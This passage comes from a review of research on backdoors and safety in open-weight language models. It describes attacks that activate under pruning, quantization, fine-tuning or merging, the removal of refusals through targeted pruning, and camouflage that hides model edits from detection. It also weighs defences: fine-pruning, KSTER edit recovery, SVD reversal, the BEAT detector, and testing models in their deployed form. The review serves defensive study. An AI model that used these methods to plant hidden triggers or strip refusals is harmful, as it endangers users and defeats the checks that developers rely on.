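Restoring the correction worked well when the researchers knew where it was, which supports their account of how the attack works. Guessing its location worked much worse on most models, because training had raised the scores of the correcting weights and other weights now scored lowest. The guess looks most successful on Llama with SparseGPT, where the attack was already weak. Someone with the original model could make a better guess by computing the old scores, but could also just prune the original.

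Fine-tuning the pruned model was quicker. Egashira and colleagues pruned Qwen to the 2:4 pattern and trained it further while keeping the removed weights at zero. Training on general instructions made the model more useful but didn't stop the attack. When half of the examples were harmful requests paired with refusals, the attack's success rate fell almost to zero within five training steps, and the model became about as useful as with general training alone. However, the user has to know what is wrong with the model to choose the right examples, and a user who knows that could discard the model instead.

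Quantizing the model after pruning does not defend against the attack. Rounding Qwen's weights to 4 bits reduced the jailbreaking rate only from 76.7% to 69.3% after 2:4 Wanda pruning, and increased it from 50.7% to 64.7% after 2:4 SparseGPT pruning.

### Backdoors that need both pruning and a trigger

A pruned model is harder to test if its hidden behaviour also needs a trigger. In *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, Evans and Tanner (2026) studied backdoors of this kind, which Tian and colleagues had demonstrated in image classifiers in 2021. The attacker trains the complete and compressed versions of the model together. The goal is that, when the trigger is present, the complete version still gives the right answer but the compressed version gives the attacker's answer.

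Their main interest is how much the weights have to change before a classifier's answer can change. Let γ be the margin, the gap between the classifier's score for the right class and its score for the next best. A change of Δθ in the weights can alter the answer only if

γ ≤ √2 · L · ‖Δθ‖

where L limits how fast the scores can change as the weights change. Light pruning makes ‖Δθ‖ small, so below some sparsity the right-hand side is smaller than the margin and the backdoor can't activate on that input.

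Evans and Tanner tested this on one image with ResNet18, a small image classifier, and the margin was 2.55. At 10% sparsity the right-hand side was 1.61, below the margin, so the formula ruled out a change in the model's answer. At 12% it was 10.76, so the formula no longer ruled one out, and the answer changed at 17%. The safe range is narrow compared with the 20% to 50% that people commonly prune. It is also an estimate rather than a guarantee, because they measured L near the model's current weights, and the formula needs a limit that holds all the way from those weights to the pruned ones.

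The table shows their results for magnitude pruning. Success is the percentage of triggered inputs that produced the attacker's answer, and accuracy is measured on ordinary inputs.

| Model and task | Sparsity | Success: unpruned → pruned | Accuracy: unpruned → pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ten kinds of image | 20% | 12.1 → 96.1 | 93.7 → 93.4 |
| MobileNetV2, ten kinds of image | 20% | 13.3 → 15.6 | 92.6 → 92.7 |
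| MobileNetV2, ten kinds of image | 50% | 13.3 → 95.4 | 92.6 → 91.9 |
| RoBERTa, questions about a text | 5% | 1.0 → 99.7 | 76.3 → 76.3 |
| Phi-2, questions about a text | 20% | 32.0 → 99.3 | 90.0 → 64.5 |

The attack success rates for the unpruned image classifiers are close to chance, which is about 10% here. The clearest result on language is for RoBERTa, a small text model, where removing 5% of the weights activated the backdoor without reducing accuracy. However, the attacker had trained the model for that exact sparsity and pruning method, so this test is easier than the one Egashira and colleagues used.

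Phi-2, a small generative language model from Microsoft, is weaker evidence. Its backdoor already worked on almost a third of triggered questions before pruning, and pruning lowered its accuracy by more than 25 points. A version with an ordinary backdoor, active at every sparsity, lost only 2.5 points at the same sparsity, so the training used to delay the backdoor's activation until pruning must have made the model fragile. A user would probably reject the pruned Phi-2 as useless before anyone typed the trigger.

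### The same design with quantization and fine-tuning

Quantization suits this kind of attack even better than pruning, because the attacker can work out exactly how far each weight can move before it rounds to a different value. If the software rounds to the nearest tenth, every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Egashira and others introduced in 2024, which was followed in 2025 by an attack on the widely used GGUF format. The attacker trains a harmful model, finds the range in which each weight rounds to the same value, and then trains the model to behave well without leaving those ranges. Quantizing the model makes it harmful again. Dardini and colleagues used this method to make two translation models swap words for friend and enemy in invented military messages.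 The models swapped none of these words at full precision and 56% to 85% after quantization, but the attack lowered their scores on a standard measure of translation quality by 5 to 6 points. Its success also depended on the rounding method. In one model, an attack prepared for 8-bit rounding swapped 84% of the terms at 8 bits, 46% under one 4-bit method and 5% under two others.

The attacker doesn't have to supply the whole model. In *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) left the base model unchanged and trained a low-rank adapter to respond to the small errors that quantization introduces into the base. One adapter, made for content moderation, labelled 7.3% of a chosen class of unsafe requests as safe when the base was at full precision. After quantization with any of the five methods used in training, the rate was between 48% and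 94%, while an adapter that hadn't been tampered with stayed at 10% or below. With other settings of the same methods, the rate fell to as low as 25%, and with 8-bit quantization it fell to 12%. Comparing the adapter's decisions before and after quantization exposed at least 99% of the attacks.

Fine-tuning can also activate the harmful behavior, as Gloaguen and colleagues showed in 2025. The attacker has less information in this case, because the user's own training data determine how the weights change, much as the unknown other models do in a merge. Some other ways of saving computing power leave the weights unchanged but can still activate a backdoor. *Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack against Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes such a backdoor in models that read images. It stays dormant while the model processes all the pieces into which the software divides an image, and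 becomes active when the software discards or combines some of them.

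## How pruning affects safety when nobody has planted an attack

Pruning can weaken a model's refusals even if nobody has tampered with it. The effect depends on which weights are removed. Ordinary pruning removes the weights that seem to matter least for general text. An attacker can instead remove the weights that matter most for refusing, and a defender can try to remove the ones that hold a backdoor.

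### Ordinary pruning

Egashira and colleagues pruned untampered models as a control for their attack. The table gives the percentage of 300 harmful requests that each model answered harmfully, with its average score on five benchmarks in brackets.

| Model | Unpruned | Wanda 20% | Wanda 50% | Wanda 2:4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.7 (71.2) | 9.3 (70.4) | 22.0 (57.0) | 29.0 (37.6) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.3 (67.3) | 6.7 (67.6) | 16.3 (44.8) | 29.3 (22.1) |
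| OLMo-2-7B | 3.0 (63.3) | 2.3 (62.6) | 3.7 (51.5) | 21.7 (36.1) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0 (70.3) | 0.0 (70.3) | 1.7 (62.3) | 6.0 (47.5) |
| Mistral 7B | 43.7 (58.2) | 43.3 (57.9) | 53.3 (47.2) | 70.0 (32.2) |

At 20% sparsity, none of the three pruning methods changed any model's harmful rate by more than 1.7 percentage points, which is within sampling error. Pruning in the 2:4 pattern made all five models more harmful. The pruned models also refused more harmless questions (OLMo's refusal rate on these rose from 2.5% to 6.9%), so they became worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

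Wanda at 50% and Wanda 2:4 both remove half of the weights, but 2:4 has to remove two from every group of four neighbouring weights. If the weights in one group have scores of 9, 8, 7 and 6, it removes the 7 and the 6, even if another group contains nothing above 1. This does more damage to the whole model, including its refusals, so most of the pruned models that became much more harmful also became much less useful. Qwen at 50% sparsity is more worrying, because its harmful rate nearly tripled while it kept four fifths of its benchmark score.

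Severe damage can also make a model look safer. Magnitude pruning at 50% lowered Qwen's harmful rate to 5.7%, below that of the unpruned model, but left it too damaged for practical use. The judge counted only answers with real harmful content, which a badly damaged model may be unable to write.

Larger models lost less safety. Under 2:4 Wanda pruning, the harmful rate rose from 3.0% to 13.3% for Qwen2.5-14B and from 4.0% to 7.0% for Qwen2.5-32B. Both models belong to the same family, so the pattern may not hold for others.

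*UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) is a broader comparison of seven compression methods, including Wanda and SparseGPT at 50% sparsity, on more than 40 datasets. It also concludes that a compressed model can keep its performance without keeping its safety, fairness or privacy. The loss of performance varied by task. When Wanda removed half of Llama 3.1 8B's weights, the model kept 84% of its original score on knowledge tests but only 40% on reasoning tests, so a user who checked only its knowledge would underestimate the damage.

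### Removing whole blocks

Structured pruning can weaken refusals even when it removes a fairly small part of the model. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed an eighth to a quarter of the blocks from four chat models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models' refusal rates on unsafe prompts fell from 66–97% before pruning to 29–51% after.

These figures probably overstate the harm. The study used a keyword judge, which counts nonsense as compliance, and the pruned models kept at most 7% of their original scores in maths and in calling software functions. Dhoka and colleagues did not check whether the answers to unsafe prompts were harmful.

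After removing blocks from a model, people usually fine-tune it to recover some of its abilities. Whether its refusals recover depends on the fine-tuning data. The original Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones. When safety examples made up a sixth of the fine-tuning data, the pruned model again refused most unsafe prompts and many harmless ones. Without safety examples, it refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones.

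A single safety score would hide this change. Dhoka and colleagues average the share of unsafe prompts refused and the share of harmless prompts answered. The original Qwen scores (97 + 49)/2 = 73, and the version trained without safety examples scores (50 + 94)/2 = 72. The scores are almost equal, even though the second model refuses only about half as many unsafe prompts.

### When pruning makes a model refuse more

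In an earlier study, moderate pruning made some models refuse harmful requests more often. In *Pruning for Protection*, Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) combined 225 harmful tasks with ten jailbreak prompts, such as instructions to play a character without morals. They used Wanda to prune only the attention layers. At 20% sparsity, Llama 2 Chat's refusal rate rose by an average of 8.5%, with little loss on benchmarks. At 30% sparsity, the model refused less often than it had before pruning. Vicuna also improved, but Mistral, the least safe of the three before pruning, hardly changed.

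Hasan and colleagues suggest that pruning makes the model less easily distracted by the story around a harmful request. Their other tests give this improvement only weak support. On 5,720 jailbreak prompts built from a different set of requests, 20% pruning raised refusals from 5,699 to 5,706. They also tried an automated attack on ten requests. It succeeded four times on the unpruned model, never at 30% sparsity, and four times at 40%. They call the result at 30% statistically significant (p = 0.03), but they tested four levels of sparsity. If the tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about 11% of the time.

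This doesn't directly contradict the control tests above, because Egashira and colleagues also pruned the feed-forward blocks and did not put their requests inside jailbreak stories. Both studies found that removing 20% of the weights does little harm to refusals. Hasan and colleagues' results suggest that removing this much can help a model with strong safety training if the user prunes only its attention layers.

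Pruning can improve safety more when the weights to remove are chosen with safety in mind. *Safety-Potential Pruning for Enhancing Safety Prompts Against VLM Jailbreaking Without Retraining* (2026) reports that Llama 2 7B Chat, pruned this way to 50% sparsity, resisted 91.6% of attacks without a safety prompt, while the unpruned model resisted 90.2% with one. But the pruned Vicuna resisted only 6.3% without a safety prompt, and with one, it was less safe than the unpruned Vicuna given the same prompt. Pruning can strengthen refusals that a model has already learned, but there is little evidence that it can create them.

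Another approach is to remove the weights that help a model produce harmful answers. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) raised a model's refusal rate on one set of prompts from 55.7% to 93.2%. The pruning made phrases of refusal more likely and the first words of unsafe answers less likely. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), such pruning made aligned models refuse more and models without alignment training refuse less. The researchers then disabled the refusals to see what else had changed. The pruned Llama and some versions of OLMo still gave fewer harmful answers than before, so they had lost some of their ability to produce them. In Mistral and another version of OLMo, this reduction disappeared, which suggests pruning had mostly made them more likely to refuse.

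### Removing the weights that matter for refusing

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, tested how few weights someone would have to remove to disable refusals. They scored every weight for its importance to refusing harmful requests and, separately, for its importance to following ordinary instructions. They then removed weights that ranked high only for refusing.

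In Llama 2 7B Chat, removing less than 3% of the weights this way raised the attack success rate from 0% to over 90%. The model's average accuracy on six ordinary tasks fell from 58% but stayed above 50%. Wei and colleagues call this loss mild, but guessing would score about 38% on these tasks, so a fall to 50% would remove about two fifths of the model's advantage over guessing.

The researchers had to exclude the useful weights from pruning. When they simply removed the weights that mattered most for refusing, accuracy fell to about 35%, no better than guessing. A model this damaged stops refusing because it no longer works, but the study's keyword judge would still count its answers as successful attacks.

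Removing this 3% of the weights is enough to disable refusals, though other weights may contribute too. Wei and colleagues also tried to protect refusals by freezing the most safety-critical weights, so that fine-tuning could not change them. With 67% of the weights frozen, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples still raised the attack success rate to 89%, compared with 94% when nothing was frozen. With only ten examples, freezing reduced the rate from 53% to 23%. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism.

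They tested only two sizes of Llama 2 Chat, because few other openly available models had strong safety training at the time. They found that refusing and ordinary abilities overlap less in the feed-forward layers than in the attention layers. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) likewise locates refusals in feed-forward layers in the middle of the network.

Later work has tried to make refusals depend less on a few weights. *Mask2Shield* (2026) switches off the neurons (units inside the network) that matter most for refusing and trains the model to refuse without them. To test this, the study again identified the neurons that mattered most in each trained model and removed them. Across ten model configurations, 26% to 89% of 313 harmful prompts succeeded without the protective training, compared with 0.3% to 14% with it.

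*Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) introduced a similar method that removes the critical neurons gradually during fine-tuning. It reduced attack success by up to 90%, but only for some attacks. Both results suggest that refusals are concentrated in a few places because of the usual training methods, and that developers can reduce this concentration. They don't show that refusals would survive fine-tuning, which can weaken them without removing particular neurons.

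Wei and colleagues' results also suggest why ordinary pruning can weaken refusals. Calibration data is usually general text, so a weight that matters only for refusals can get a low importance score and be removed early. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) proposes a method meant to prevent this, which keeps the parts of the model needed for refusals when it detects a suspicious prompt. At a pruning ratio of 0.3, its refusal rates were up to 50% higher than those of the method it builds on, for the same amount of computation.

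### Pruning as a defence against backdoors

Pruning can also remove a backdoor, if the backdoor is in parts of the model that ordinary inputs don't activate. In 2018, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg proposed fine-pruning, a defence based on this idea. The defender runs clean data through a network, removes the neurons that respond least, and fine-tunes what remains on clean data.

Suppose three neurons have average responses of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.02 to clean inputs, and the trigger raises the third neuron's response to 5. Removing the neuron that is least active on clean inputs, the third, disables the backdoor and hardly affects ordinary answers. But if the backdoor works through the first two neurons, the same defence still removes the third and leaves the backdoor in place.

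Tests on language models have had limited success. In *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2025) tried six ways of removing attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer. They tested BERT, a small text classifier rather than an LLM, on classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The backdoors made the model classify negative reviews as positive when they had a particular sentence structure or writing style. The defender had clean reviews but didn't know the trigger.

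The table shows the percentage of negative reviews that the model called positive when they contained the trigger. All the pruning methods included fine-tuning on clean reviews. PURE is an earlier defence that also removes attention heads.

| Defence | Sentence structure | Writing style |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 41.7 ± 4.0 | 35.4 ± 2.1 |
| Fine-tuning with larger steps | 33.4 ± 3.9 | 28.2 ± 3.8 |
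| PURE | 34.5 ± 0.9 | 29.5 ± 2.2 |
| Removing heads with the smallest gradients | 31.7 ± 0.9 | 30.3 ± 1.4 |
| Removing heads by reinforcement learning | 35.5 ± 2.0 | 28.1 ± 1.5 |

The best pruning method for each trigger did better than ordinary fine-tuning, but hardly better than fine-tuning with larger steps. The backdoor may not have caused all the remaining errors. In Arora and colleagues' tests of merging, a clean BERT model misjudged 16.8% of reviews that contained a sentence-structure trigger. Chapagain and colleagues don't report this figure for a clean model, so it's unclear how much of the backdoor survived.

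Pruning can be far more destructive on models that generate text. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) tested how well backdoored models wrote code after various defences. Averaged over four backdoors, Llama 3.1 8B solved 49.0% of the programming problems before any defence, 2.2% after ordinary pruning and 0.6% after PURE. PURE had barely changed BERT's accuracy on ordinary reviews, probably because judging reviews demands much less of a model than writing programs does. The study's own method, DECNIP, targets particular neurons and kept the coding score at 47.6%. A low attack success rate after ordinary pruning or PURE would be weak evidence that the backdoor was gone, because a model this badly damaged may also be unable to carry out the attacker's instructions.

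Fine-pruning relies on the backdoor being in little-used parts of the model, and attackers have no reason to put it there. In the pruning-activated attack, Egashira and colleagues trained the harmful behaviour into the highest-scoring half of the weights, so removing the other half leaves the behaviour almost intact. Pruning further would eventually remove it, but would also remove weights the model needs for ordinary work.

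Fine-tuning usually changes nearly all of a model's weights, so a backdoor can end up in important weights even if the attacker doesn't target them. This may be why pruning had no effect on the Merge Hijacking backdoor.

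## Detecting and undoing tampering

How well a defender can find tampering depends on what they can compare the suspect model with. Some defenders have a trusted copy of the base model, a few also have a record of every change made to it, and many have only the suspect model. A defender can also test the model's behaviour instead of examining its weights, but the result depends on whether they test before or after merging or pruning.

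### Subtracting a trusted base

Subtracting the base model's weights from the suspect model's shows which weights differ. If the only change was one ROME edit, the difference is zero everywhere except in one matrix, where all the rows are multiples of the same row. Ordinary fine-tuning, by contrast, usually makes small changes to nearly all the weights.

The shared row also points to the edited subject. ROME's change to the matrix is D = Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where k is the subject's key, so every row of D is a multiple of C⁻¹k. The defender can estimate C from ordinary text and multiply by it:

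DC = Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀC = Λkᵀ

Every row of DC is a multiple of the key, so the defender computes the keys of many candidate subjects and looks for one that points in the same direction as those rows.

Suppose C has 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the edited subject's key is (1, 1). The rows of D are then multiples of (0.5, 1). An unrelated subject's key, (1, 2), has a cosine similarity of 1 with these rows, while the edited subject's key has 0.95, so the defender would pick the wrong subject. After the defender multiplies D by C, the rows are multiples of (1, 1), so the edited subject's key has a similarity of 1 and the unrelated subject's key has 0.95.

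A batch of MEMIT edits changes the matrix in several directions, normally one for each fact. Each row of DC is then a mixture of the edited subjects' keys. The row space is the set of all such mixtures, and a candidate scores highly if most of its key lies in that space.

### Recovering the edited facts

*Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) turns this calculation into a method called KSTER and presents it as an attack on privacy. If a company edits a model to erase somebody's phone number, anyone with both versions can work out whose number was erased and ask the older version for it. A defender can use the same method to find out what an attacker inserted, and Sun and colleagues also suggest it for auditing.

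KSTER recovered between 93% and 100% of the edited subjects in tests on GPT-J, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with batches of 10, 50 and 100 edits made by MEMIT or AlphaEdit. A simpler method that compared only the two models' outputs did almost as well on some small batches but recovered as few as 43% of the subjects in batches of 100.

Since the key identifies only the subject, KSTER finds the changed fact by measuring the entropy, or uncertainty, of each model's next-token prediction. Entropy is close to zero when a model gives one token almost all the probability, as edited models usually do for inserted facts. KSTER scores each candidate question by dividing the fall in entropy by the entropy after the edit. A fall from 4 to 0.1 scores 39, while a fall from 4 to 2 scores 1.

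For MEMIT edits from CounterFact, KSTER ranked the right wording first for 35% to 57% of subjects and in the top 20 for 94% to 99%. It did worse on zsRE, which phrases facts as questions, ranking the right wording first for 4% to 40% and in the top 20 for 55% to 90%. Some of the mistakes would matter little to a defender. When one edit changed where a band "was created", KSTER ranked similar wordings such as "was developed in" higher. A defender would still learn that somebody had changed the band's place of origin.

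Anyone using KSTER must know the editing method, and their lists of candidate subjects and questions must include the right ones. Estimating C is easier, since 100 text samples were enough for MEMIT edits and 10 for AlphaEdit. Scoring a subject takes only one short run of the model, so a defender could check a long list of medicines, companies and public figures.

A backdoor is harder to identify this way. The row space would point to the trigger's key, but the defender's list of candidates wouldn't include a phrase that the attacker invented. If the trigger were a single token, the defender could try every token in the model's vocabulary. Sun and colleagues tested only edits to facts, so it's unclear how well the method would work on backdoors.

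The same paper proposes a way to camouflage edits, which is meant to protect erased data but would be just as useful to an attacker. In a test with 100 edits to Llama 3, perfect recovery would put the edited subjects in the top 100 places among the candidates, for an average rank of 50.5. Their actual average rank was about 51 without camouflage and 394 with it, and 96% of the camouflaged MEMIT edits still worked. Stronger camouflage damaged the edits, and AlphaEdit's success rate fell to 46%.

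When camouflage hides the subjects of the edits, a defender with the base model can still detect that the model was edited. The difference between the two models is confined to a few matrices, and its rank is only about the number of edits. The defender can then reject the model without knowing which facts changed, or copy the original matrices back.

### Changes made after the edit

An edit is easy to see only if little else has changed. If the publisher fine-tunes the model after editing it, subtracting the original weights gives the sum of both changes. Full fine-tuning can change a matrix in thousands of directions. An edit with a strength of 5 stands out if fine-tuning's strongest direction has a strength of 1, but it is hidden if several of fine-tuning's directions have strengths of 8 or more.

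The order of the changes also matters. If the attacker fine-tunes the model before editing it, the subject's key comes from the fine-tuned model and may not match the key the defender computes from the base model.

Merging weakens the signal further. A merging coefficient of 0.3 shrinks an edit of strength 5 to 1.5, and merging also adds the other models' changes. Shrinking doesn't change the edit's direction, but TIES and DARE also delete individual entries, so the edit's rows are no longer multiples of each other. For example, deleting the 4 from the rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) leaves (1, 2) and (2, 0).

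Sun and colleagues' main tests compare each model immediately before and after editing, so their recovery rates may not hold for a model that was fine-tuned or merged after editing. An attacker can easily add such a step before publishing the model. The step could weaken the edit as well as hide it, but BadEdit's backdoors mostly survived further training, so a defender can't rely on it to weaken the edit.

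### A full record of changes

A full record would contain every checkpoint between the base and the published model, with the data and settings used at each step. The defender could then subtract each checkpoint from the next, which would isolate an edit even if the publisher fine-tuned the model later. This would also make a false description easier to catch. If the record described a step as fine-tuning but the difference had a rank of one, the defender would have good reason to suspect an edit.

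The defender can also repeat steps and compare the resulting weights. Editing, merging and pruning need little computing power, and repeating them with the same settings should give almost exactly the same weights. For DARE, the record must also include which entries the software deleted at random. Repeating a round of fine-tuning takes as much computing power as the original round and may not reproduce the weights exactly.

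A record makes tampering easier to undo because the defender can go back to the last good checkpoint and repeat only the later steps. If a Task Arithmetic merge included an edit D with a coefficient of 0.3, the defender can remove the edit without repeating any steps by subtracting 0.3D from the merged weights, since Task Arithmetic only adds. Subtraction is less reliable if the model was fine-tuned after the edit, because that training may have adapted to the edited weights.

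However, a record of a merge can be complete and accurate even if one of the merged models contains a dormant backdoor, so the record would also have to cover how each of those models was trained. The publisher could also falsify the record, which is why signatures and proof of a model's origin matter. Sun and colleagues suggest that platforms consider making "edit auditability" a standard requirement. Most users currently have no such record, and many models on Hugging Face lack even a documented parent model.

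### Recognising edited facts without the base

A defender who has only the suspect model can look for the unusual confidence that editing leaves. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) describes a classifier that does this using a model's internal state and next-token probabilities. The researchers trained it on 63 edited and 63 unedited facts at a time, then tested it on other facts in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J.

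The classifier's F1 scores, which combine the share of edited facts it flags with the share of flagged facts that were edited, were 91% to 98% for ROME and 74% to 89% for MEMIT. Scores were lower for two methods that train a separate network to compute the edits, at 54% to 81% for MEND and 62% to 76% for MALMEN. These methods change the model's confidence in edited facts less distinctively.

Even the scores for ROME would be too low for searching a whole model. About half of the test facts were edited, but in a real model, perhaps one fact in 10,000 would be. The classifier's results for ROME imply that it wrongly flags 1.4% to 8.7% of unedited facts. A defender who checked 10,000 facts to find one edit would therefore get 140 to 870 false alarms. The classifier is more useful to someone who already suspects a particular answer and wants to know whether it came from an edit or from training.

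The classifier also worked about as well when the researchers trained it on edits to an original model and tested it on edits to an instruction-tuned version. They tuned the models before editing them, so this doesn't show that the signal survives fine-tuning. When the training and test edits came from different datasets, the classifier's scores were still 83% to 91% for ROME but fell as low as 7% for MALMEN.

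The classifier also has to be trained on the editing method the attacker used. Mao and colleagues trained a similar classifier for their May 2026 benchmark. It detected ROME and MEMIT edits accurately when it had been trained on the same method, but generalised poorly to other methods. They report these tests only for GPT-2 XL, a small model from 2019, so the results are weak evidence of how well detection works on current models.

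### Reading and reversing an edit from the weights

*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* tries to work from the weights alone, without a list of facts to check. It first looks for the edited matrix by measuring how similar each matrix's rows are to each other. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, more than 80% of the rows in the update that ROME adds to a matrix point in the same direction, which makes the edited matrix's rows much more similar. In Llama 3, about half of the update's rows point in each of two opposite directions, so their effects on the average similarity cancel out and the test doesn't detect the edit.

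To identify the inserted answer, the researchers made a training set of 600 edited matrices whose answers they knew. They put each matrix into the model in turn, gave the model the same meaningless input, and trained the other weights in that layer until the model produced the inserted answer. They could then put in a new edited matrix and read off its answer.

Each matrix used to train this method was the original matrix plus one edit, so training it this way requires the original weights, although the study describes the method as needing no access to them. A defender who has only the suspect model would have to add training edits on top of the attacker's, which may work less well.

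A defender can reverse an edit without a training set. Singular value decomposition splits any matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces, sorted by strength. A ROME edit makes a large change in one direction, so it is usually among the strongest pieces, which the defender removes. For example, if the pieces have strengths of 9, 2 and 1 and the edit is the strongest, removing that piece undoes the edit and leaves the other two intact.

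The table gives results for single ROME edits, in per cent. The last two columns show the model's answers after the researchers removed the 15 strongest pieces.

| Model | Inserted answer identified | Original answer restored | Inserted answer still given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.4 | 93.9 | 1.0 |
| GPT-J | 97.6 | 78.7 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.5 | 80.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2 | 62.6 | 24.5 |

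Removing a false answer is easier than restoring the true one. The test for restoration is strict, though, because the reversed model's next token must exactly match the original model's. Calling David Beckham a "footballer" instead of a "soccer player" counted as a failure. Reversal did no measurable harm to Llama 3's scores on six general language tests.

Other editing methods are harder to reverse. For single MEMIT edits, the best results restored 55% of answers on Qwen and 75% on Mistral. For batches of 1,000 edits, the best results ranged from 47% to 67%. AlphaEdit avoids the directions that existing knowledge uses most, so its edits aren't among the strongest pieces. Restoring 81% of the answers in GPT-2 XL required removing 475 pieces from each edited matrix, and restoring 64% in Llama 3 required removing 2,162. The method for identifying the inserted answer succeeded on fewer than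 3% of AlphaEdit's edits.

With a trusted base model, KSTER found at least 93% of the subjects that AlphaEdit had edited. The two figures aren't directly comparable because one measures finding the subject and the other measures finding the inserted answer, but the gap suggests that a trusted base helps considerably. An attacker who expects defenders to have only the suspect model can choose AlphaEdit.

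The defender also has to decide how many pieces to remove. The researchers could find the best number by comparing the results with the original model's answers, but a defender without the original model can't make that comparison.

Mao and colleagues claim that changes to the weights are hard to reverse without the original model. They tested reversal only on false statements placed in the prompt, and recovery was partial and depended on how the defender worded the correction. The results for ROME contradict their claim, but those for AlphaEdit and for large batches of MEMIT edits partly support it. In their position paper, Youssef and colleagues call for research on tamper-resistant models and on countermeasures.

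### Testing before and after a merge

All the methods so far look for edits. A defender worried about backdoors in general can test the model's behaviour instead. Chen and colleagues did this with BEAT, the detector that missed SMOKE's backdoor before merging but found it afterwards.

BEAT attaches the suspicious input to a probe, a harmful request that the model should refuse, and measures how much the model's output changes. A working trigger in the input switches off refusals, so the model starts to comply with the probe. Without a trigger, the refusal should stay mostly unchanged.

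Chen and colleagues report the results as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen input with the trigger gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen input without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect detector gets 100%. Suppose two triggered inputs score 0.9 and 0.4, and two clean ones score 0.5 and 0.1. The triggered input has the higher score in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 75%.

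| Model | Base model | SMOKE model before merging | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.2 | 50.2 | 94.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.9 | 57.4 | 96.3 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 74.6 | 51.1 | 100 |

Before the merge, the trigger had no effect on the model's refusals, so BEAT had no change to measure and did not miss a working backdoor. None of the base models contains a backdoor, but two of them scored above 70%, probably because an odd phrase slightly changes a model's output whatever it means. A score of 75% is therefore not evidence of a backdoor.

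The results after merging are impressive, but the test was easy. Chen and colleagues used 100 harmful requests with the trigger and 100 without it, so they already knew the trigger. The results show that BEAT can recognise a triggered request, but not that somebody scanning a model before release could discover an unknown trigger.

BEAT is better suited to checking users' requests as they arrive, because the attacker then has to supply the trigger. The operator would have to run the model at least one extra time for each request and choose a score above which to block a request. All the clean inputs in this test were harmful requests, so the test doesn't measure how often BEAT would block ordinary questions.

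### Testing the model that will run

The most direct precaution is to test the model in the exact form that users will run, after any merging, pruning or quantization. The table compares this with testing only the downloaded file.

| Attack | Downloaded file | Form that will run |
|---|---|---|
| False fact inserted by editing | Visible if the tester asks about the subject | Visible if the edit survives and the tester asks about the subject |
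| Refusals removed without a trigger | Visible | Visible if the change survives |
| Ordinary or merge-surviving backdoor | Visible only with the trigger | Visible only with the trigger |
| TrojanMerge | Partly visible in some models | Visible after merging |
| MergeBackdoor and SMOKE | Not visible, even with the trigger | Visible after merging, but only with the trigger |
| Pruning-activated attack without a trigger | Not visible | Visible after pruning |

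Testing a model in its final form helps most against attacks that need no trigger. If a pruned model answers 90% of harmful requests, a tester who tries ten will almost certainly notice. Weaker effects take more questions to detect. In one of the pruning tests described earlier, the model mentioned a restaurant chain in 4.7% of its answers. A tester would need to ask 63 questions for a 95% chance of seeing the chain mentioned even once, and might not recognise one mention as an attack.

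Unknown triggers remain the main problem. A vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10¹⁵ three-word phrases, and trying them all at a million per second would take about 32 years. A tester can instead look for side effects, such as weaker refusals without the trigger, but some of the merged SMOKE models showed almost none.

The time needed to test merged models depends on who does the testing. Suppose a safety test takes ten minutes on one machine. Testing a merge of every possible pair of the 3,027 fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct would mean about 4.6 million tests, which would take a platform 87 years even with only one merging method and one set of coefficients. Testing the roughly 160 merges that people have made would take about 27 hours, and each person who makes a merge has only one model to test.

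Pruning has fewer combinations to test. Egashira and colleagues used seven pruning settings, so a platform could prune a popular model in all seven ways and run the same test on each version in a little over an hour. It couldn't cover every sparsity level and set of calibration data, but their attack usually worked under several settings at once, so even a few tests would have a good chance of exposing it.

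If a model fails a test and a trusted version is available, going back to that version is safer than repairing the model. Restoring pruned weights, calibrating with refusals and diluting a backdoor by merging all worked in some settings and failed in others. A model that passes needs another test whenever somebody changes its weights, since rounding alone made one SMOKE model unsafe.

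## What the attacks mean for sharing open weights

Several people often handle a model before it reaches the user. The developer uploads a checkpoint to a hub such as Hugging Face. Somebody else fine-tunes, edits, merges or prunes it and uploads the result. Another person may then convert that version into a smaller or more convenient file, which the user downloads. The table outlines what people typically check along the way.

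| Who handles the model | What they typically check | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The original model's abilities and safety | How the model behaves after others change it |
| Hub | Files, for malicious code and leaked passwords | Harmful behaviour in the weights |
| Modifier | Some benchmark scores | Dormant attacks in the models they started from |
| Converter | Whether the new file runs | Harm that the conversion itself activates |
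| User | Whether the answers look right | Anything they don't ask about |

Only the hub handles every upload, so its checks matter most to users who know nothing about a model's publisher.

### What Hugging Face scans for

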